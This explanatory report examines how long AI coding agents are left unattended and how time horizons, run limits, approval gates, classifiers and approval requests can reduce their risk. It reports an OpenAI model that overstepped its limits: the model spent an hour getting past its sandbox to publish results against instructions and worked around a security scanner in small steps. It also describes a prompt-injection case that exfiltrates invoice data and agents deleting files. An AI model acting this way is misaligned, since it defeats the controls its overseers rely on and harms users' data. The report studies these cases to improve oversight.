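In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured, so some models have two published time horizons. On the new set, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

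The interval is so wide because METR has few very long tasks and more often has to guess how long a person would need for them. To find where success falls to 50%, METR also needs tasks the agent fails. If an agent passes nearly everything, the 50% point lies near or beyond the longest tasks, and a handful of results can move it by many hours. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

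*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents METR's newest results, was published on 20 November 2026 and covers tests of public models on work relevant to AI research and development. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations designed by the models useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The longer tasks should ease the shortage of tasks at the top of the scale, but a single time horizon is still not valid for every kind of work.

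### Whether failures build up at a constant rate

A 50% success rate is too low for most unattended work, so a supervisor would like to know how much shorter a task must be for the agent to succeed 80% or 99% of the time. The simplest assumption is that the agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute the task would take a human.

Call this failure rate λ. The chance of getting through *t* minutes without a fatal mistake is then *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. By definition the chance at *h* is one half, so *e*<sup>−λ*h*</sup> = 0.5 and λ = ln 2 / *h*. Putting this value back gives

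*S*(*t*) = 0.5<sup>*t*/*h*</sup>

The success rate is one half for a task of length *h* and halves again with each additional *h*. Setting the success rate *S*(*t*) to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, *t* = *h* × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32*h*.

For Claude Opus 4.5, *h* was 289 minutes on METR's original tasks, so the formula gives an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR's value was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The formula also overestimates the 80% horizon for GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's values as 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, while the formula gives 44 minutes at 80%.

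The table compares the constant failure rate with a logistic curve drawn through METR's two values for Opus 4.5 (β is then about 0.58).

| Length of task for a person | Success under a constant failure rate | Success on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 578 minutes | 25% | 40% |

The agent fails more often on short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict, and less often on long ones, probably because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for a model. METR's results for GPT-5 fit this explanation. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each attempt at every task, it would have succeeded on all six attempts for only about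 one task in 64.

Shortening tasks therefore improves reliability less than the formula predicts. A supervisor who used the formula to limit Opus 4.5 to tasks of up to 93 minutes would expect it to succeed at least four times in five, but on the logistic curve it would complete the longest of those tasks only about two times in three. Knowing which kinds of task the agent reliably completes would help more than a shorter limit.

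The 27-minute figure falls in a range where time horizons are hard to estimate precisely. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty was almost flat for tasks that take a human between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose nearly linearly elsewhere. If a 5-minute task is nearly as hard for a model as a 25-minute one, a small change in the model's success rate can move its 80% horizon a long way within that range.

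Horizons at higher success rates are even harder to estimate. Assuming a constant failure rate gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while the logistic curve gives about seven seconds. Both are estimates rather than measurements. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. It therefore has no horizon for the level of reliability that a company would want before leaving an agent alone with something valuable.

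### How long people leave Claude Code alone

METR's tests have no user, so they don't measure how often people step in. Anthropic studied this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (18 February 2026), using millions of interactions from Claude Code, its coding agent, and its public API, through which other companies build agents on Claude. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from beginning to end. The API data covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic sees only separate tool calls and cannot reliably join them into sessions.

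The study's unit of time is the turn, which starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Approving a command is not listed as ending a turn, so a turn may contain several human decisions. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a software vendor's analysis of separate Claude Code data, ends a turn at any human input, which is closer to operating duration as defined here.

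The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the preceding months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

The figure declined somewhat after mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that this brought in a wider mix of sessions, and that people returning from holiday swapped hobby projects for more tightly defined work. The newsletter Latent Space reads the same chart as a dip followed by a rebound when Claude Opus 4.6 came out. A change in who uses the product could raise the figure as well as lower it, so the earlier increase does not prove that any individual user was leaving the agent alone for longer.

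More experienced users gave the agent more freedom. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in roughly 20% of their sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to new users approving each action beforehand, and so rarely needing to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

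This is plausible, but Anthropic points out that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it. Interruptions are only partly a safety check. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate does not measure whether anyone was watching the 91% of turns that ran without interruption.

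Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to ask for missing credentials or access, and 11% to get approval for an action. These stops shorten the operating duration, though no rule requires them. Anthropic acknowledges that they may not come at the right moments. An agent that is wrong but confident also has no reason to ask.

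On the API, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Of the 998,481 calls in the whole sample, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Those results depend on Claude's classifications. Anthropic's staff could not read the conversations, for privacy reasons, but they checked the method against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it classified cases as having no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower than 87%, 67% and 73%. It also could not distinguish real financial trades from simulated ones, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest-looking calls were security tests.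 The turn lengths are more reliable because Anthropic measured elapsed time directly.

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and counts actions instead of minutes. A typical session had about four turns. Each user prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Claude took about 16 actions per turn when it controlled the planning, and eight when the user controlled the execution. It took about 12 actions per prompt when the user seemed to be an expert in the task, and about five when the user seemed to be a novice.

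Both studies measured operating duration only in interactive sessions. The June study excludes non-interactive use, where a script or another program starts the agent, though it describes this as a substantial share of activity. Nobody is waiting at the keyboard during these runs, so the longest unattended runs may well be missing from the figures.

### Testing the "deployment overhang"

Anthropic concluded from its February study that models can handle significantly more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls the "deployment overhang". If this is right, users could leave agents alone for longer without getting worse results.

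One argument that Claude could work alone for longer than people let it is that its longest turns grew smoothly. If ability alone decided how long people let Claude work, those turns should have jumped in length whenever Anthropic released a better model. The smooth growth suggests that something else, such as users' trust, also limited them. But Anthropic also lists product improvements and more ambitious tasks as possible causes, and neither shows that Claude could have worked alone for longer.

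Data from Anthropic's own staff provide some better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Less intervention evidently did not prevent better results. But the study does not hold the model, the tasks or the users' skill constant. If the model improved over those months, people may have intervened less because it needed less help. That would mean people were giving the model more autonomy as it became more capable. A stronger test would give the same model similar tasks, randomly assign short or long intervals between human checks, and compare the results.

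Anthropic also compares METR's figure of nearly five hours (289 minutes) for Opus 4.5 with its own longest turns, which it puts at about 42 minutes in this comparison, but says the two are not directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a person would need for the task, while Anthropic's is the time the agent runs, and this difference could account for most of the gap. An agent working five times as fast as a person would finish a 289-minute task in 58 minutes, and one working seven times as fast would finish in 41. METR's 80% horizon for the same model is 27 minutes of human work, which would take the agent only a few minutes at either speed.

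Results from real work are evidence against a large general overhang. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimates for its own research. In October 2026, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. By contrast, METR estimated in March that Opus 4.6 had a 50% success rate on tasks of about 12 hours. The models and tasks differ, and OpenAI's figures would understate its agents' abilities if researchers intervened unnecessarily. But OpenAI also found that output that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct, which suggests that much of the supervision was useful.

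In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with forecasts based on METR's chart. He argues that the forecasts greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that an AI can do, and finds that the gap at 80% success widened between June and October. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, the research group that published the test. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee.

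People mostly stay involved even at a company that builds the models. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how Anthropic uses AI in its research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that much of the speed-up METR found came from people using models as research assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Anthropic's researchers know the models well and have access to stronger ones than the public does, so if they still supervise closely, inexperience is unlikely to be the main reason.

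An overhang probably exists for some coding work, where automatic tests catch mistakes and people can undo them. A user who approves every edit to a well-tested program may be gaining little. The evidence doesn't support extending the claim to work that needs judgement or to irreversible actions. The study also measures how far the agent gets with its tasks, but a company deciding how long to leave an agent alone must also consider how much harm a failure could do.

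### Exposure between checks

One way to assess the risk of letting an agent run unchecked is to count the irreversible actions it may take before anyone looks. Suppose an agent takes two actions a minute, a person checks it every 45 minutes, and 0.8% of its actions are irreversible. It takes 90 actions between checks, and on average 90 × 0.008 = 0.72 of them are irreversible. If each action has the same independent chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one between checks is 1 − 0.992<sup>90</sup>, or about 51%.

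The expected number of irreversible actions between checks is *n* × *r* × *T* × *q*, where *n* is the number of agents, *r* the rate at which each one acts, *T* the interval between checks and *q* the share of actions that are irreversible.

| Interval between checks | One agent | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 0.012 | 0.12 |
| 45 minutes | 0.72 | 7.2 |
| 8 hours | 7.7 | 77 |

The example does not describe a real product, because the 0.8% comes from Claude's classification of API calls, while the 45 minutes is close to the length of the longest turns in Claude Code. Irreversible actions are also often harmless, since most emails to customers are correct. The share of irreversible actions varies with the job. An agent that only edits files under version control, which keeps every earlier version, may take none all day, while one that answers customers takes them constantly. A company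 can lower *q* by restricting tool access, for instance by letting the agent draft emails but not send them, and then let it run longer without a human decision at the same exposure.

Running agents in parallel multiplies the number of irreversible actions possible between checks, even if no single agent runs for longer. Ten agents checked every 45 minutes can together take 7.2 irreversible actions between checks. To get back to 0.72, a person would have to check each agent every four and a half minutes. Even at 45-minute intervals, ten agents require one check every four and a half minutes on average, and people with that workload are likely to approve things without reading them.

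Parallel work also makes turn length a poor guide to autonomy. Anthropic notes that when Claude hands parts of a job to other agents ("subagents"), the turn can get shorter because the parts run at the same time. Measured by turn length, autonomy would then seem lower, even though the agents had taken just as many actions without a person. Counting actions across all the agents avoids this problem.

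### Limits on a run

A developer can put a ceiling on exposure by limiting the run itself, with the harness enforcing the limit.

A time limit ends the run after a set period, such as 30 minutes. It is easy to understand, but a fast agent takes more actions in that time than a slow one, and an agent that spends most of it waiting for a program to finish may take hardly any. If the harness stops the agent halfway through a set of linked changes, it can also leave the system in an inconsistent state, for example with only half the records moved to a new database. A better design stops the agent from starting new work when time is short and lets it finish or reverse the changes already under way.

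A step limit caps the number of tool calls, which is a closer measure of exposure. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* describes a test by the technology site VentureBeat in which four models tried to repair five kinds of fault in a real program of about 8,400 lines, with three attempts at each and at most 70 tool calls per attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in nine of its 15 attempts, for $29 in all. With a limit of 100 calls, it succeeded in ten, for about $33. One extra success in 15 could easily be chance, but a developer could use the same method to look for the point where a higher limit stops being worth it. At the 0.8% rate of irreversible actions per call, going from 70 calls to 100 would raise the expected number per attempt from 0.56 to 0.8.

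Step limits don't restrict how much an agent can do in each step. An agent that can write and run programs could delete a thousand files in a single tool call. Step limits therefore work best with narrow tools, or with a separate count of the changes an agent makes.

Spending limits cap the cost of the computing an agent uses. They are useful against overspending and against an agent that keeps repeating a failed approach. According to TechRadar, the median researcher at OpenAI spent $2,400 a day on coding agents in October 2026, and those at the 90th percentile spent $23,000. But an action's cost has little to do with the harm it causes, since a mistaken order to delete a database costs almost nothing to issue. If an agent can start subagents, they should all draw on the same budget, or the agent could get around its limit by dividing up the work.

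At a checkpoint, the harness saves the state of the work and pauses the run until a person decides whether it should continue. Where checkpoints are placed matters more than how often they occur. If an agent is going to move a customer database, one checkpoint after it has written the plan and another after a trial on a copy would catch most mistakes while they are still easy to fix. A check every 20 minutes might come just after the irreversible step. The person also needs a short summary of what has changed and what comes next, because a log of 90 actions is hard to judge in a minute or two.

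Expiring permissions can stop an agent's work when nobody checks on it. Suppose the agent's permission to write to a database lasts an hour and only a person can renew it. If that person forgets to check, the agent loses access and the work stops, whereas with an ordinary reminder the agent would carry on. The drawback is that work sometimes halts unnecessarily, perhaps in the middle of the night, and users may respond by asking for permissions that last a week.

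### A model that kept trying

The exposure calculation assumes that risky actions make up a fixed share of what an agent does. OpenAI found a case where this assumption fails. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods.

When earlier models ran into a sandbox restriction, they stopped and returned to the user. This model often kept trying. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only to an internal channel, but the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on a public site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending about an hour looking for a way past the sandbox's restrictions before it found one and published the results. Earlier models had given up on that step. In another case, a security scanner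 blocked the model, which then worked around the scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable alone.

OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused internal access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, trained the new model to do better, and gave users a clearer view of what the agent had done during a session. The largest change was a monitor that reviews the whole run instead of one action at a time. If the agent seems likely to bypass a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

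OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the following several weeks. The replays could not reproduce each situation exactly, and OpenAI graded the results itself. It published the report a day before it acknowledged that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. That intrusion happened in a test rather than ordinary internal use, so it does not contradict the report, but safeguards on internal use give no protection in a test that runs without them.

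For a model this persistent, the danger depends on what happens during a run as well as how long it lasts. An agent may take as many actions in an hour of ordinary work as in an hour of looking for a way past a restriction. A 30-minute limit would probably have ended the attempt to publish, but it would also have ruled out the long research runs OpenAI built the model for. A harness could instead shorten the time allowed without a human decision when an agent meets a restriction, for example by pausing the run after two failed attempts until a person decides whether it should continue. The agent could still work for hours on a proof, but it could not spend hours trying to get out of its sandbox.

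## Approval of actions while an agent is running

Even with limits on its tools and running time, an agent can take actions that are usually right but occasionally disastrous, such as deleting a folder or publishing new code. A developer can add an approval gate, which makes the harness hold such an action until a person allows it. The gate helps only if that person can tell a harmful request from a routine one, and evidence from 2026 suggests that people often fail to.

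### How a gate sorts actions

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a gate with three stages. The harness first checks the action against a list of forbidden actions and blocks any match. It then checks a list of permitted actions and lets any match through. Any other action waits for a person to decide.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to clear old test data out of a project. The agent first asks to list the files in the project folder, and the harness runs that command because it is on the permitted list. The agent then asks to delete a subfolder. That command is on neither the permitted list nor the forbidden list, so the harness shows the request to the programmer and waits. If the agent mistypes a path and asks to delete the programmer's whole home directory, which is on the forbidden list, the harness refuses without asking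 anyone. Because the harness checks the forbidden list first, a broad permission such as "allow deletions" can't let that command through.

Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. If the categories are too coarse, the approval gate blocks harmless work, and if they are too fine, the lists become hard to maintain.

The lists are also less reliable than they look, because harnesses often match the text of a command and not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents that destroyed, corrupted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. In 77 reports, rules on the harness's own file tools did not cover shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), so an agent that could not read a file with the official tool could print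 it with a shell command. In 52 reports, a filter on shell commands failed. A filter that blocks the usual delete command does not stop a line of Python that deletes the same file. Some dangerous actions therefore go through without a person seeing them.

### Four things a person can approve

Coding agents differ in what they ask people to approve. Claude Code offers all four main arrangements, and Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation page describes how they worked in late November 2026.

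| What the person approves | Claude Code's version | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | Manual mode asks before most file edits, shell commands and network use | The number of requests |
| A plan | Plan mode blocks edits until the user accepts a written plan | The agent may need steps that the plan left out |
| A class of actions | "Accept edits" mode allows edits and common file commands, including deletion, in the working folder | The class may include actions the user never pictured |
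| The task, with a classifier checking the actions | Auto mode sends risky actions to a second model | The classifier makes mistakes |

People seem to give plans more thought than single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. It probably helps that a plan comes once and in ordinary language. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because it is dangerous. The agent can also depart from a plan that the user has accepted. After the user accepts a plan, Claude Code switches to another mode, such as auto mode or approval of each edit, and that mode has to catch any departure.

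Approving a whole class of actions spares users the most prompts and takes the least thought. Zhong and colleagues give an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a user wanted one word replaced in one file, Codex showed a long script and offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. Codex's rules match the beginning of a command, so accepting the offer would also allow edits to other files. Claude Code users write broad rules too. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, which permit nearly as much.

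*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives little reason to expect that writing rules in advance will spare people from making decisions while an agent is running. The study tested whether people choose better when they write rules before the work begins. Its 113 participants had no professional software background. Some approved each action, some left the decisions to a model, and some wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence. The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the run. In their group, the agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond the user's request, 133 of them after the person had approved them. The rule-writers approved such actions at a higher rate than either of the other groups, though Yan calls the analysis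 exploratory.

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules. It then allows reading and most edits in the working folder, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the contents of files or web pages, so an attacker can't influence it directly with text hidden there. By default it blocks actions such as deploying to a live system, mass deletion in cloud storage, and destroying files that existed before the session. The agent receives the reason for a block and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness resumes asking the user. If a script started the agent and nobody is there to ask, the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working.

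Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to publish anything until they have reviewed it. The classifier enforces such a limit as long as the message remains in the record it reads. In a long session, the harness may condense the conversation and lose the message. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the harness applies in every mode.

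Coding agents have different default approval settings, and these change quickly. Zhong and colleagues compared six agents and found that Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let the agent edit project files without asking, while Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot asked first. Claude Code now starts interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, so it no longer asks before most of these edits.

### Approval fatigue

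Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. The testers did coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command.

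Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue. But testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue explains only part of the failure. Many may never have read the requests closely. They also had less to lose than people working on their own projects, who might take more care.

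Practitioners describe their own habits more favourably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 to see whether they recognised the same patterns. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

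Most of them try to save their attention for the requests that matter. About three quarters look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. This is sensible, but it works only if dangerous requests look dangerous. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking command that runs whatever code the file contains.

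The researchers recruited volunteers for the practitioner study, largely through professional contacts and social media, and nobody observed them at work. The study is therefore better evidence of why people stop reading than of how many do. Participants probably also described themselves too favorably. In the survey, 73% claimed to fully understand how their agents behave, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves, described partial understanding or none.

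For their study of file damage by agents, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from GitHub, where programmers record faults in software. Missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let actions run without approval, often by switching on "YOLO mode", which allows everything. In 31, the approval request contained too little information for the user to judge it. Some reports fall into both groups. One user turned off Cursor's deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

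These counts cannot be used to estimate how often approval fails, because nobody files a report when a person reads a request and refuses it. They do allow the user's part to be compared with other causes. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports and weaknesses in the harness to 218. Zhong and colleagues argue that the harness also causes much of the users' behaviour, since people turn the prompts off after answering hundreds that give little information.

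### Whether a classifier should replace the person

Anthropic ran its classifier on the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The classifier blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total blocked to 943.

Every command in this comparison was dangerous, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A fair comparison also needs to measure how often the classifier blocks harmless work. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, reports a block in about 10% of sessions, but this figure does not show how many of the blocks were mistakes.

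Anthropic's other evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. A model graded real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In a prompt injection test, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with no permission checks, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average, so there were almost none left for the classifier to stop.

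All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the product and wants its agents to run for longer, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for modest bias to explain. For routine coding, a classifier is probably safer than a person clicking through requests. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense only if they review them much more carefully than the testers did.

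### A reviewer with limited attention

If the reviewer's attention runs out, asking a person to approve more actions may catch fewer unsafe ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this with 125 actions a coding agent might propose. Turan chose many that are hard to judge, and labelled each of the 125 as safe, needing approval or forbidden. A language model scored most of the unclear ones for risk from 0 to 100, while fixed rules scored the clear ones. A guard then sends ("escalates") every action above a chosen score to a person and lets the rest run.

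The reviewer in the model catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of *C* reviews and then gets steadily worse. The chance of catching a dangerous action at review number ℓ is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous request among the first 25. The share caught then falls to half by the 50th request and to one in five from the 65th onwards.

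Lowering the threshold lets fewer dangerous actions run unseen, but the extra requests wear the reviewer out before some of the dangerous ones arrive. With a capacity of 25, the best setting escalates 64% of actions and lets 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% if the guard escalates everything. With a capacity of 50, the best setting escalates 72% of actions and lets 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% under full escalation.

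Turan says that this is a modelling result, with no human trial. The assumed fatigue curve largely determines the outcome. There are only 125 actions, and 83 of them need approval or are forbidden, a far higher share than in ordinary work. The labels are one person's judgement, and when Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, they agreed only moderately.

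The result also depends on a guard that can tell risky actions from safe ones. If the guard chose actions for review at random, asking the reviewer less often would never help, because even the most tired reviewer in the model catches one dangerous action in five.

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off between the two effects. Suppose an agent proposes ten dangerous actions a day among many harmless ones. Guard A flags 20 actions for review, including eight of the ten dangerous ones. Guard B flags 500, including all ten.

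| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 20 | 500 |
| Dangerous actions among them | 8 | 10 |
| Share the reviewer catches | 90% (fresh) | 50% (tired) |
| Dangerous actions caught | 7.2 | 5 |
| Dangerous actions that go ahead | 2.8 | 5 |

Guard A does better even though two of the ten dangerous actions never reach its reviewer. Guard B would match it if its reviewer caught 72% of the dangerous actions. Guard A would lose its lead if it found only five of the ten, since a fresh reviewer would then catch 4.5 on average.

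The results are worse with the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment. At 17%, Guard A's reviewer would catch about 1.4 of the ten dangerous actions. Guard B's reviewer, who would make nearly all the decisions after the 50th request, would catch about 0.6. Most of the dangerous actions would go through with either guard. Asking for approval less often is still worth doing, but it won't be enough unless people also get better at judging what they see.

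An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, the attack needed 50 harmless actions to succeed 40% of the time against a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions, and about 100 against a guard that escalated 26%.

### Monitoring instead of approval

Experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often, so they may have replaced approval with monitoring. In the practitioner survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents during the work. But 40.2% also said they let agents run with little active monitoring, and 42.1% said they sometimes skip the agent's displayed reasoning because they are short of time, tired or faced with too much of it. One interviewee said it was impossible to follow several subagents at once.

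Monitoring also has to catch the error in time. In the file-damage study, users noticed the harm at once in 83% of the reports that recorded when they noticed it. But 40% of the reports that recorded whether the files could be recovered involved permanent loss. A user can notice a deletion immediately and still be unable to recover the files. The 83% figure also probably overstates how often users notice harm at once, since people rarely report damage they haven't noticed.

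Reviewing the finished code can't replace approving an agent's actions while it runs. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of those actions may never appear in the code the agent produces. For example, if the agent sent a password to a stranger while working, the final program could show no sign of it.

A convincing test would plant harmful actions in copies of real projects and record when each one became irreversible. Researchers would randomly assign experienced users either to approve actions or to monitor them, then measure how many harms each group stopped before that point, how many harmless actions it interrupted and how much time it spent. The planted harms should include some that develop slowly and some that happen at once, and they should be rare, because people watch more closely when they expect trouble.

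Monitoring is always too late to stop an action that takes effect instantly and can't be reversed. Write staging avoids this problem by delaying the effect. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that stages every change an agent makes to files until the user accepts it. It also takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can see what changed and return to an earlier state. Agents found and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS, and users had to step in less.

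YoloFS asks the user before an agent opens certain files, such as those that hold passwords, because reading a secret can't be undone. It covers only files, so it can't undo other actions, such as sending an email. Users must also still spot bad changes in the final list, which could become another thing they accept without reading.

### What a request should show

Most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to a survey by Wang, Li and Tian (2026), *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. Some show no context. Even a careful reader may be unable to judge the action from such a request.

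Sometimes a person can't judge an agent's next step from any description of that step alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy full invoice records into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but the file's contents were copied from records the user did not allow the agent to send.

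Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of approval request on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer decided whether to approve six harmless actions and six that broke the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
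| The user's original limits and a full log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the fourth version of the request, the user read that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. The user had to decide whether that broke the instruction. The statement linked to the logged events behind it so the user could check them.

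Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The added benefit of moving from a log to a stated effect is less certain. After adjustment, it was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people did equally badly with both versions, approving 7 of 30. The benefit may also be smaller in ordinary use. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, which must have made the volunteers more cautious, and even with the short description they refused 45% of unsafe actions, far more than Anthropic's testers did.

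More informative requests also take longer to read, so they are practical only when the gate sends few of them. At 33.2 seconds each, Guard A's 20 requests would take about 11 minutes a day, while Guard B's 500 would take more than four and a half hours.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that approval requests show whether and how someone can undo the action. For a deletion, this might read: "Deletes 214 files. 202 are in version control and can be restored. 12 have no other copy." A user could quickly approve the deletion if the 12 were scratch files, or stop it if they were contracts. The recommendation follows from what practitioners say they consider, but the researchers did not test it.

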